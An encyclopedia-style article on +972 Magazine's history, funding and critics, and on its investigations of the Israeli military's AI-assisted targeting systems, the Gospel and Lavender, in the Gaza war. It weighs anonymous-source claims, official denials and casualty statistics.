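# +972 Magazine and its investigations of Israeli AI targeting systems

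## Who runs +972 Magazine, who funds it and how it reports

+972 Magazine is an English-language online magazine of news and opinion about Israel and the Palestinian territories. Left-wing Israeli and Palestinian journalists run it and publish many of their investigations jointly with Local Call, a Hebrew news site. The magazine is best known abroad for Yuval Abraham's reporting on the software that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has used to produce bombing targets in Gaza. Abraham described a system named the Gospel in November 2023 and another named Lavender in April 2024. The 2026 film *NAZA* also covers the subject.

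The war in Gaza began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and a ground invasion that killed tens of thousands of Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry.

Arguments about the targeting software depend on a few terms. A decision-support system recommends an action that a person must approve, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target by itself. Under the laws of war, distinction requires that attacks be directed only at fighters and military objects, and proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military gain. A strike on a real militant can therefore satisfy distinction but violate proportionality if the commander expects it to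 kill too many nearby civilians.

### From shared blog to nonprofit newsroom

In August 2010 a few journalists in Tel Aviv who already blogged in English agreed to share a site. Sources usually name five founders: Lisa Goldman, Ami Kaufman, Dimi Reider, Dahlia Scheindlin and Noam Sheizaf. Tablet's *Wake Up Call*, from January 2012, names four, omitting Scheindlin, while NGO Monitor's *Nine-Seven-Two (+972) Magazine*, a profile by a Jerusalem watchdog group hostile to the site, names six, adding Yuval Ben-Ami. The founders felt that English-language discussion after the Gaza war of 2008–09 did not reflect events on the ground, according to +972 Magazine's *Our story*, and they paid for the platform themselves. They named it after the international dialling code for both Israel and the West Bank. The Nation's *Israel's New Left Goes Online*, from February 2012, noted the appeal of a politically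 neutral number.

At first nobody drew a salary. Writers posted what they liked, editors corrected typos and checked for legal problems, and the group voted on new members. Today a small paid staff edits the magazine, with Ghousoon Bisharat as editor-in-chief and Haggai Matar as executive director. Bisharat said in the Global Investigative Journalism Network article *+972 and Local Call* that in spring 2025 there were six full-time employees, that Abraham worked for both the magazine and Local Call, and that freelancers wrote much of the rest.

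A registered Israeli nonprofit called 972 – Advancement of Citizen Journalism has been the legal publisher of +972 Magazine since August 2011. Since 2014 it has also published Local Call, together with Just Vision, an American nonprofit. Several writers write for both sites, so "+972 and Local Call" in a byline usually means one investigation published in two languages.

### The money

The publisher posts its main sources of income, donor by donor, in +972 Magazine's *How we are funded*. The four largest regular lines since 2018, in US dollars, are these:

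| Year | Reader support | Just Vision, for Local Call | Rockefeller Brothers Fund | Open Society Foundations, for Local Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 201,400 | 135,600 | 70,000 | 83,300 |
| 2019 | 414,800 | 127,000 | 70,000 | 91,600 |
| 2020 | 403,000 | 125,000 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| 2021 | 463,000 | 130,000 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| 2022 | 385,000 | 148,000 | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| 2023 | 712,553 | 184,000 | 100,000 | 106,000 |
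| 2024 | 1,222,000 | 177,000 | 100,000 | 57,000 |
| 2025 | 1,034,705 | 130,000 | 100,000 | none listed |

Reader support made up about 57% of the listed income in 2025. This category includes small grants and "donor-advised" donations made through the New Israel Fund, a charity that supports progressive groups in Israel. In donor-advised giving, a donor gives money to a charity and recommends where the charity should send it. NGO Monitor counts $1.7 million in grants that the fund authorised for the magazine between 2019 and 2023, when listed reader support totalled about $2.4 million. If that total includes the grants, which seems likely but is unconfirmed, around 70% of reader support passed through the fund, and a few large donors could have given much of it. The fund also directly gave the magazine $10,000 for a speaking tour in 2011 and $60,000 in 2012.

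The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is affiliated with Germany's Green party, gave the magazine €6,000 in 2011. It later gave no more than about $16,000 a year, and last appears on the magazine's list of funders in 2022. The Open Society Foundations, founded by George Soros, are usually said to have given $450,000 between 2018 and 2021, but the magazine's entries for those years add up to $324,900. Part of the difference may have gone to Just Vision, a co-recipient of the grants.

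Two other discrepancies are harder to settle. In an August 2025 interview with Valenti (2025), *+972 Magazine, the information out of the chorus in Israel and Palestine*, Bisharat said the magazine receives no money from foreign governments. NGO Monitor, using filings with Israel's registrar of nonprofits, counts 1,133,743 shekels from foreign governmental bodies between 2012 and 2024. The magazine's own list includes $26,000 in 2024 from CFI, the French media development agency, so Bisharat's statement cannot be true for the whole period. NGO Monitor also puts total income for 2024 at 4.4 million shekels, roughly $1.2 million, but the magazine's list for that year adds up to $1.84 million.

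Readership grew with the war. Bisharat told Valenti that the magazine averaged 120,000 readers a month and had 1.6 million over the preceding year, ten times the level before October 2023. Writers still quote a breakdown by country from 2012, when the site was eighteen months old and its editors told The Nation that about 40% of readers were in the United States and about 20% in Israel and the Palestinian territories. No breakdown as recent as Bisharat's figures has replaced it.

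### Politics, critics and a prize

The editors state their politics openly. +972 Magazine's *Get +972 directly in your inbox* promises "accurate and fair journalism" about people "working to oppose occupation and apartheid". In Nieman Reports' *‘A Unique Model of Journalism’*, Bisharat told the Nieman fellows, journalists on study leave at Harvard, that she believes in accuracy and fairness but not in objectivity. She calls Israel's war in Gaza a genocide.

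Outside publications agree that +972 is on the left. *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (Bet Levi, 2025), published in the right-leaning daily Israel Hayom, called it "left-wing". In 2012 The Nation found its writers "uniformly progressive", though divided over whether the conflict should end in one state or two. The same article included criticism from both left and right. Gershom Gorenberg, a veteran of the Israeli left, worried that the site habitually relieved Palestinians of any responsibility for their situation, and the conservative writer Shmuel Rosner called it "group therapy more than information". Tablet judged that about half of the site's output was reporting that followed sound news-gathering practice and the rest was commentary in support of causes. The targeting investigations belong to the reporting half.

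The best-known attack came in January 2012, when NGO Monitor criticized the Böll Foundation for its €6,000 grant. Its head, Gerald Steinberg, accused the magazine of "biased, one-sided perspectives" and of using "the hateful 'apartheid' analogy". According to later accounts, NGO Monitor called the magazine antisemitic. Weinthal's original report, *Shoah Foundation ends work with Israeli NGO that supports 'Nakba.'*, is narrower. It paraphrases critics, including NGO Monitor, as saying that the word "apartheid", applied to Israel, meets the criteria of modern antisemitism, and it does not quote Steinberg making that charge.

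Sheizaf, then the magazine's editor, replied in *Right-wing group, Jerusalem Post launch public attack on +972* that the group had avoided debating the content of the articles and was trying "to delegitimize and silence us" by frightening donors. He added that the site's 2,000 posts held views that often conflicted. The foundation kept funding the magazine. Berthold (2012), who directed the foundation's Israel office, wrote to Steinberg that it disagreed with some articles and rejected others, but trusted the editors and would not interfere. In its current profile, NGO Monitor still lists opinion pieces and vocabulary, and does not challenge the facts of the Gospel or Lavender reports.

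In 2025 the Nieman fellows gave the magazine the Louis M. Lyons Award for Conscience and Integrity in Journalism. Their citation, in the Nieman Foundation's *Journalism Awards*, mentions its reporting on military uses of artificial intelligence. The award is evidence of the magazine's standing among journalists, but the fellows judged published work and had no access to the anonymous sources behind it.

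### Sources and the censor

Abraham is an Israeli reporter who co-directed *No Other Land*, the Oscar-winning documentary about the expulsion of Palestinians from the West Bank area of Masafer Yatta. He described his method at a journalism festival in Perugia in April 2025, which GIJN covered. Some of his sources joined or rejoined military intelligence after 7 October, came to believe they were taking part in atrocities, and want Israelis to know. Others see nothing wrong with what they did and talk about it freely. He telephones them. "I have a good Israeli accent, I'm not threatening, they just talk," he said. He asks more about the rules soldiers worked under than about individual misconduct, because he thinks decisions made high up cause the most deaths.

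Soldiers who disclose secret intelligence work risk prosecution, and some of Abraham's sources describe acts that they themselves regard as crimes, so his sources speak anonymously. This makes their accounts harder for readers to judge. An account is much more credible when a source who is ashamed of a practice and a source who is proud of it describe it in the same way, but a reader who sees only "an intelligence officer" can rarely tell which kind is speaking.

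Israeli outlets must submit stories on military and intelligence matters to the military censor before publication, and the censor can strike out sentences or ban the whole article. Abraham told Nieman Reports that journalists may not mention that the censor has intervened. The magazine counted 613 banned articles across the Israeli media in 2023, then the highest figure since its annual count began in 2011. In 2024 it counted about 1,600 banned articles and partial cuts in more than 6,000 others. Jonathan Adler, an editor at the magazine, attributed part of the rise to outlets submitting more articles.

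Editors also drop ideas before anyone reports them, because the censor may ban a story after weeks of work. Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, gave GIJN the example of a January 2024 story about bunker-buster bombs that released lethal gas in Hamas's tunnels. The censor allowed a much fuller version only after it emerged that the gas had also killed Israeli hostages. The censor may therefore have barred details from these investigations. Its approval doesn't mean a story is accurate, because it checks for damage to security, not for mistakes.

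A partner such as The Guardian makes up for some of this. It has its own reporters and its own leaked documents, and it is based outside Israel, while the censorship laws, as Abraham describes them, apply to outlets based in the country. A large foreign newspaper is also harder for a multinational company to ignore.

### The Microsoft test

Outsiders can't check most of what Abraham's military sources say about targeting. An August 2025 investigation is different because Microsoft, which had its own records, had to respond. In *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, which +972 Magazine published with Local Call and The Guardian, Abraham reported that Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Abraham and Guardian reporter Harry Davies wrote the newspaper's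 version, *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025).

The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and used internal Microsoft documents that The Guardian had obtained. Before the project, Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it defined as suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and, according to the investigation, won his support for a segregated area within Azure. Sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour". The documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters could not tell how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence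 sources said the unit's stored calls had helped to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several others said the project had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

Microsoft replied that it had known nothing of any surveillance of civilians, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for ten minutes. In May, Microsoft (2025) had announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. On 15 August it opened a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling, citing the "additional and precise allegations" in The Guardian's report. Smith, the company's president, gave employees the first findings on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services,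 and had disabled specified subscriptions.

Microsoft examined its own accounts, emails and contracts and did not open the customer's files. Its findings support the existence and location of the storage, but do not establish how many calls the unit kept, whether anyone used them to choose targets, or what Nadella understood in 2021. Smith said that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access. He thanked the newspaper but did not mention +972 or Local Call.

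After publication, the IDF's spokesperson stated that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. But Microsoft had said in May that it supplied the defence ministry with Azure cloud and AI services, and in September it cut some of them off. The denial was wrong unless the spokesperson was drawing a fine distinction between the army and the ministry. This is a reason to read the IDF's short, categorical denials of other reports with some care, though it doesn't prove any of those reports true.

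Microsoft faced other pressure besides the investigation. In February 2025, the Associated Press had published its own inquiry into the Israeli military's use of Azure, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access products over Gaza surveillance*, and employees had been protesting for months. The practical effect on Unit 8200 may have been small. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, reported that the unit moved the data out within days of the August story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

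Microsoft made more lasting changes to its own rules in June 2026, after the outside inquiry had finished. It tightened its human-rights procedures and its supervision of defence contracts, Fialkov (2026) reported in the Israeli trade press in *בשל סערת המעקב של צה"ל*. The stricter checks apply to security clients worldwide, and employees have new channels for raising concerns, Adelson (2026) reported in *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* for the Israeli news site Ynet.

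## The November 2023 investigation of the Gospel

Abraham's first major article on how the Israeli military chooses what to bomb relies largely on witnesses, unlike the Microsoft story. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published jointly on 30 November 2023, draws on conversations with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, including people from military intelligence and the air force. Abraham also used testimony and data from Gaza, as well as official Israeli statements. He concluded that the army had bombed more sites that were not distinctly military, had loosened its limits on civilian deaths, and had used the AI-based Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) to produce more targets than ever.

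Some of the seven sources were describing earlier wars. Three who explained the purpose of strikes on high-rises had planned or carried out such strikes in the past. A security official who had taken part in previous operations said that "to my understanding" the army could now mark the home of any Hamas fighter, whatever his rank. Another source had worked in the army's new targeting unit. Veterans of earlier wars can describe the army's categories and procedures well, but they can only infer what changed after 7 October.

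### Four classes of target

Abraham's sources divided the bombed sites into four rough categories. Tactical targets are ordinary military targets, such as armed cells, rocket launchers, weapons stores and headquarters. Underground targets are mainly tunnels, some of which run beneath homes that may collapse when a bomb hits. Power targets are high-rises and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices. The fourth category is family homes, which the air force destroys to kill one resident it suspects of belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

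The sources said there was no military activity in most of the targeted homes. On 10 October 2023 an air strike on an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood killed 40 people. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on one of the upper floors but was out at the time.

One source who had served in earlier offensives said that for power targets, the army wanted high-rises in which at least "half a floor" could be linked to Hamas, because that gave it a military justification. Several sources said the real aim was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. They insisted that the army never chose a tower without some link to an armed group, and that in earlier wars it emptied the building first. Evacuation took two or three hours. The army used phone calls and warning missiles to get people out, and drone footage to confirm that they had left. Planners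 therefore assumed that no civilians would be killed.

On 11 October 2023 the army's spokesperson said that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days of the new war, or 49%, were power targets. There had been nine in the whole of the 2021 war, all of them high-rises. The army had probably broadened the term since then, because it counted 312 power targets in the neighbourhood of Al-Furqan alone, far more than the towers there could account for. The sources' statements about toppling towers in 2021 may therefore not apply to all 1,329 targets.

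Warnings also became rarer. The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, told reporters that "roof knocking", hitting a roof with a small munition to warn residents, no longer applied "where there is an enemy". +972 Magazine found that Israel had destroyed at least two residential high-rises without warning. Residents said that about 120 people were buried under one of them, the 12-storey Al-Taj building. Abraham assumed that such towers were power targets but had no document to prove it.

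### From data to target file

The army had acknowledged the Gospel four weeks before the article, in a statement on 2 November 2023. The statement said that the system used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", and quoted a senior intelligence official who promised great damage to the enemy and minimal damage to non-combatants. It also said, according to Brumfiel (2023) in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, that the Gospel sends a recommendation to a human analyst, who decides whether to pass it to the forces in the field. Unit 8200 developed the system, which won an innovation award in 2020.

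In a Ynetnews interview earlier in 2023, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi described the army's targeting directorate, a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers, as a "machine" that generated 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war. He said the army had once produced 50 a year in Gaza. He added that the army attacked half of the new targets, a detail missing from the quotation in Abraham's article.

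So nobody disputes that the Gospel exists or that the army values it for its speed. The account of what happened between a recommendation and a strike comes from anonymous sources. They described the steps roughly as follows:

1. The software processes more data than "tens of thousands of intelligence officers" could handle. Nobody has published a list of its inputs. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which promotes military cooperation between the two countries, told Brumfiel that they probably include phone messages, satellite images, drone footage and seismic sensors.
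2. It recommends places to attack, including private homes where suspected militants live. (Lavender, by contrast, marked people.)
3. The target file states how many civilians the strike would probably kill, under the heading "collateral damage". Five of the sources confirmed this.
4. A person looks over the target before the attack but, according to a former intelligence officer, "need not spend a lot of time" on it.
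5. Officers may attack if the expected deaths fall within the general limit then in force. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", they could act on every file that predicted five civilian deaths or fewer.

The last step gives the commanders who set the limit great power over the number of available targets. Suppose an officer has three files, with two, five and nine expected deaths. Under a limit of five, the officer can act on the first two. If a commander raises the limit to ten, the officer can also act on the third, without any new intelligence or work by the software. In earlier wars, one source said, the army approved strikes on a house with five expected deaths only when a senior Hamas commander was known to live there.

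It is uncertain how much the software does by itself. *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, considers it much more likely that machines find patterns in the intelligence and people create the target, which would still speed up the work. The source from the targeting unit described something in between: "We prepare the targets automatically and work according to a checklist." The source also said that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced.

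Misztal's institute had also found a flaw in the 2021 version. The army had kept the targets that its analysts approved and discarded those they rejected, so the software had few examples of what wasn't a target. A system trained this way will tend to flag too many things as targets. Misztal hoped that the army had fixed the problem by 2023. Abraham's article gives no error rate for the Gospel.

### What the target rates show

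The army announced on 10 November 2023 that it had struck more than 15,000 targets, as JNS's *IDF has struck 15,000-plus terror targets in first month of war* (2023) reported. +972 Magazine compared this figure with those for Israel's four previous large operations in Gaza. Dividing each total by the length of the campaign gives these rates:

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
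|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The army was hitting targets about three times as fast as in 2021 and about four times as fast as in 2014. Sources told Abraham that the air force had run out of targets with military value after ten days of the 2021 war and three weeks of the 2014 war. He asked why that had not happened after nearly two months of the new war, and offered the Gospel as a possible answer.

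The table can't confirm this. Strikes were more frequent in 2012, before the army had its AI-based directorate, than in 2021, when Kochavi's machine was in use. In 2023, the army struck 537 targets a day for the first five days and about 410 a day for the next thirty, as one would expect if it was working through files prepared in peacetime. According to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, from early November, the directorate entered the war with several thousand targets ready and was adding about 150 a day. At that rate, it would have added 5,250 over 35 days, roughly a third of the 15,000 targets struck.

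In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023), a senior intelligence official said that 90% of the targets hit by the AI and hundreds of intelligence staff working together were being found and struck in real time. If that rate applied to all 11,000 targets, it would mean nearly 370 new ones a day, more than twice the Ynetnews figure. The official may have meant only the ground invasion, when troops kept running into previously hidden fighters. Neither figure separates the software's contribution from that of the staff.

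The total number of targets struck depends on what the army includes. In a bulletin for 17 November, the IDF (2023) listed more than 16,000 "strategic targets" struck in Gaza and, separately, more than 5,000 struck in "combined activity". It did not say whether the two figures overlap.

Brumfiel reported a partial estimate for 2021, that about 200 of the 1,500 targets, or 13%, came from the Gospel. Kochavi's figures would allow up to 550 if the directorate ran at full speed for all 11 days. Brumfiel found no equivalent estimate for 2023.

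Claims about the speed-up vary even more. The Jerusalem Post's briefing put it at tenfold. In November 2022 Kochavi said the directorate now produced in a month what had once taken a year, according to JNS (2022), which is a twelvefold increase. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who had worked for the government on targeting, gave Brumfiel estimates that imply at least a fiftyfold increase. Kochavi's comparison of 100 targets a day with 50 a year implies a 730-fold increase. Some of these figures compare two peacetime periods and others compare peacetime with war, so they are poor evidence of what the software added.

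### The army's reply

The IDF's spokesperson told +972 Magazine that the army follows international law and "attacks military targets and does not attack civilians". The spokesperson said Hamas places its fighters and equipment among civilians, uses civilians as human shields, and fights from hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities. The army, according to the spokesperson, had given warnings where circumstances allowed, including more than 25,000 live phone conversations. The spokesperson did not address the magazine's questions about specific attacks, and the printed reply contains nothing about limits on civilian deaths or how long analysts spend on a target.

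Abraham's own sources agreed with part of this. Former intelligence officers confirmed that Hamas's tunnels run under homes and roads, and said Hamas had designed them to exploit the civilians above. Others said Hamas often tries to stop people from evacuating. Abraham also acknowledges that Israel attacked many plainly military targets. If those accounts are right, some civilian deaths would have happened under any targeting system, though the army would still have had to judge whether each attack was proportionate.

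### Faster software or looser rules

Abraham blamed both the Gospel and the army's looser rules, without trying to separate their effects. According to UN data in his article, 312 families in Gaza had lost ten or more members by 11 November 2023, compared with 20 families in the whole of the 2014 war. The number of such families was almost 16 times as high, while the number of targets was only 2.4 to 2.8 times as high. If the army had only struck more targets of the same kind under the same rules, both numbers should have grown by roughly the same factor, but the number of such families per target rose about sixfold.

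Higher limits, fewer warnings, heavier bombs, or displaced relatives crowding into one house would each have that effect. The software may also have contributed by directing more strikes at homes. The Jerusalem Post's briefing supports this, because it said the directorate could now look for low-ranking fighters whom nobody would previously have spent time on. But the army did not have to bomb a house because it found a junior fighter there, and the sources said that it used to refrain.

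Three years later, the magazine published an essay arguing that AI had been indispensable to the war. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) describes the war as a genocide and argues that Israel's leaders had the intent from the beginning and that AI "supplied" the means. The essay opens with an exchange reported by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why they had not hit 5,000. Halevi explained that the army had not approved that many. Netanyahu replied that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. Ben Daniel writes that a month later the army was no longer short of targets.

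The exchange is evidence both for and against Ben Daniel's case. A leader who doesn't care about targets doesn't need software to find them, and the army had publicly defined power targets in 2014, five years before it set up the AI-based directorate. Ben Daniel's stronger argument is that officers in the strike rooms still had to approve attacks one at a time, and the software gave them thousands of files that each looked legally defensible. Without it, he argues, the army could not have bombed on such a scale and still treated the bombing as lawful. Halevi's answer to Netanyahu does suggest that the army felt bound to have approved targets, but nobody can test whether it would still have felt bound if the files had run out.

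Official statements from the first days of the war point to policy as the cause. The IDF's spokesperson, Daniel Hagari, said on 9 October that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". Tishler said that the air force was attacking whole neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner", though he maintained that every attack had a legitimate military target. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who studies military technology, argues that Hagari's remark undercuts the usual case for data-driven targeting, which is its precision, and leaves only faster destruction. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that the benefits of such systems depend entirely on how an army uses them. With a low limit on civilian deaths and time for real checks, the same software might have spared people. On this evidence, the looser rules are the better-established cause, and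 the Gospel helped the army keep applying them to new targets.

### The database of dead fighters

Abraham's article had no count of the militants Israel had killed in their homes. Its only figure for militant deaths was an army estimate of 1,000 to 3,000 armed militants killed, when the total death toll was about 14,800. In the same month, a senior security official implied to the news site Ynet that Israel had killed over 10,000 militants.

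In August 2025, +972, Local Call and The Guardian obtained a better count from a classified database that the army's Military Intelligence Directorate maintains. It listed 47,653 people whom the directorate considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 it recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, most of them junior, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. Intelligence sources said that a specific piece of intelligence supported each death listed as certain, whereas earlier official totals had relied on field commanders' reports of how many "terrorists" they had killed.

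The reporters compared these 8,900 deaths with the Gaza health ministry's total of 53,000 for the same month. By that method, militants made up 17% of the dead and civilians 83%, or 86% if only the militant deaths recorded as certain are counted. The ministry's total is fairly reliable. Ben Daniel notes that Israeli military officials, who had disputed the ministry's figures during the fighting, reportedly accepted a toll of around 70,000 in January 2026.

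The 83% is less certain than the headline's "at least" implies, because the method counts everyone killed who is not on the database's list of dead fighters as a civilian. The investigation's sources said the list omits fighters the army could not identify by name and Gazans who fought without belonging to either group. If there were 5,000 of them, the civilian share would fall to about 74%. The reporters answer that the ministry probably undercounts the dead, which would raise the share. Even if 23,000 militants had died, the highest figure the investigation quotes from Israeli military sources, civilians would still make up 57% of the 53,000 dead.

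The army confirmed that the database exists. When +972 Magazine and Local Call asked about the figures in late July, the spokesperson described the counting as a complex intelligence process and did not dispute the numbers. Three weeks later, after The Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to "rephrase" its answer. It then called the figures incorrect and inconsistent with its systems but did not provide other figures.

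The reporters received only the totals, not the names or the intelligence behind each entry, so they could not tell how many of the 8,900 had died at home or how many had died in strikes the Gospel recommended.

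## The April 2024 investigation of Lavender

Four months after their article on the Gospel, which picks out buildings, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of software that picks out people. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published on 3 April, reported that an AI-based system of that name had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, according to the article, officers approved these people as targets after a check of about 20 seconds.

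His witnesses were better placed than the seven in the earlier article, some of whom were describing previous wars. All six were Israeli intelligence officers who had served in this war and had worked directly with AI tools for producing human targets. The magazine shared their accounts with The Guardian, which published its own report. That lends the accounts some support, but both reports depend on the same six people. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the article names none of them and said it could not verify their accounts.

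### A commander's book

Abraham begins with *The Human-Machine Team*, a book published in English in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." Five sources in Unit 8200 told him that the author was the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel. Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive later in 2021. The Guardian published his name in 2024 after what it called a "significant security breach", according to Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (2024).

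Sariel complained of a "human bottleneck" because people were too slow at finding new targets and at approving them. He proposed a "target machine" that would take in photographs, phone contacts, social media connections and battlefield information, and look for features that known militants share. His examples include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving often. People would choose the first features, and the machine would later find its own. He wrote that it could produce tens of thousands of targets, while people would still decide whether to attack.

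The book does not mention Lavender, so it is evidence of what the commander wanted, not of what the army built. Some of the features he describes would also work badly in a war. Israel told more than a million people to leave northern Gaza on 13 October 2023, and one of Abraham's sources said that Gazans change phones "all the time" in wartime, so having moved or switched phones would reveal very little about a person. Human Rights Watch acknowledges in *Questions and Answers* (2024), an analysis of four Israeli military tools, that nobody outside the army knows whether Lavender used these features.

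### People instead of buildings

An analyst can look at a building again because it stays in place, but a person moves, so the army needs a second tool to find him. Where the army chooses to attack him determines who else may die. The legal tests for objects and people also differ. According to the army's own summary of the law in IDF (2024), an object is a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use, while a person is a lawful target because he belongs to an armed group or takes a direct part in the fighting. A satellite image may show a rocket launcher, but analysts usually have to infer membership in an armed group from a person's contacts and conduct.

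The two systems could still lead to the same house, because the Gospel also recommended the homes of suspected militants.

In earlier wars, Abraham's sources said, "human target" meant a senior commander whom the army could kill at home even with civilians nearby. Officers had to confirm his rank, find his address and know when he was home, which was manageable for a few dozen men. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target. The army had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who most of them were.

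### From a score to a bomb

The army trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The software then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for people with similar characteristics, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender objected that the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A system trained on data about civil defence workers will tend to give high scores to other civilians who use their phones in the same way.

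Officers chose the score above which a person became a target. B., a senior officer who gave Abraham much of the detail, said that superiors shouted for more targets and that on days without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold". The list peaked at 37,000, but its length kept changing. When the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, police officers and civil defence staff appeared on it.

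For about two weeks, officers used Lavender's list only as an aid. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found the system 90% accurate. According to the sources, the army after that allowed officers to adopt the whole list without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had marked someone.

The only remaining check on a junior suspect's identity was for an officer to confirm that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice, because the armed wings have no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. "I had zero added value as a human," he said, "apart from being a stamp of approval." The check would miss any man whom the system had marked by mistake. By B.'s account, officers still had to consider the expected civilian deaths before a strike.

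Next, the army had to find the person. Its systems linked each suspect to a family home, and tracking programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, alerted an officer when the suspect seemed to have arrived home. One source said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function but did not confirm how it works. Such tools track a phone, and B. said that most mistakes occurred because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else.

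Three sources said that the army killed junior suspects only with unguided bombs. "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people," said one officer, C. The army therefore did not attack junior suspects who lived in high-rises, which would have required a more precise weapon, but it could destroy a low building with everyone inside.

The army's limit on civilian deaths per strike depended on the target's rank. Two sources gave limits of 15 and 20 for a junior militant. For a senior commander, the army several times accepted more than 100. A source said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October 2023. A paramedic at the scene counted 50 to 70 casualties on the first day, and residents spent five days digging people out. The actual toll of a strike could be lower or higher than the authorised number.

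The sources disagreed about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. E., another officer, said it stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Others said Lavender's list was approved about two weeks into the war, and one said the tens of thousands of names went into the tracking systems a few weeks later, once ground troops were in Gaza. If E. is right, the heaviest bombing of junior militants' homes was nearly over by the time officers could adopt the list. That would weaken Abraham's claim that thousands of people died because of the program's decisions, though not his description of how it worked.

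### Ten percent of 37,000

If 10% of the 37,000 were errors, the army had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That is only about one in every 600 of Gaza's other residents, so software can classify nearly all civilians correctly and still put thousands of them at risk.

The 3,700 figure estimates how many people were misidentified, not how many were killed. The army did not bomb everyone on the list. Its classified database recorded 8,900 militants as certainly or probably dead by May 2025, from all kinds of fighting. But the figure also leaves out everyone who died alongside a target. A bomb that killed a correctly identified fighter and ten relatives would add ten civilian deaths and no identification errors.

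The 10% error rate is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, the 95% confidence interval would be about 6.6% to 13.4%, or 2,400 to 5,000 of the 37,000 people. Lowering the threshold could affect the error rate more, because people with lower scores look less like known militants. Suppose the army found a 10% error rate in a list of 20,000 people, then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 more, 30% of whom were errors. The full list would contain 7,100 errors. The numbers in this example are invented, but B. described lowering the threshold, and Abraham reports no new sample taken after such a change.

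The error rate also depends on who counts as a militant. Abraham says in one passage that the sample tested "affiliation with Hamas" and in another that it showed 10% were not in Hamas's military wing. A civil defence worker on the Hamas government's payroll might count as affiliated without belonging to the military wing. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition as the training data, the true share of civilians was above 10%. If they required firm proof of membership, they may have counted some real fighters as errors.

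*Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, a defence of the army's conduct in The Cipher Brief, estimates enemy strength at 35,000 to 40,000 fighters. That estimate is little help in judging the list's accuracy, because a list of the right length could still name the wrong people.

### The army's denial

The army told Abraham that the systems were "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination", and that an analyst had to examine every target independently. It sent The Guardian a longer reply, which it also published on its website.

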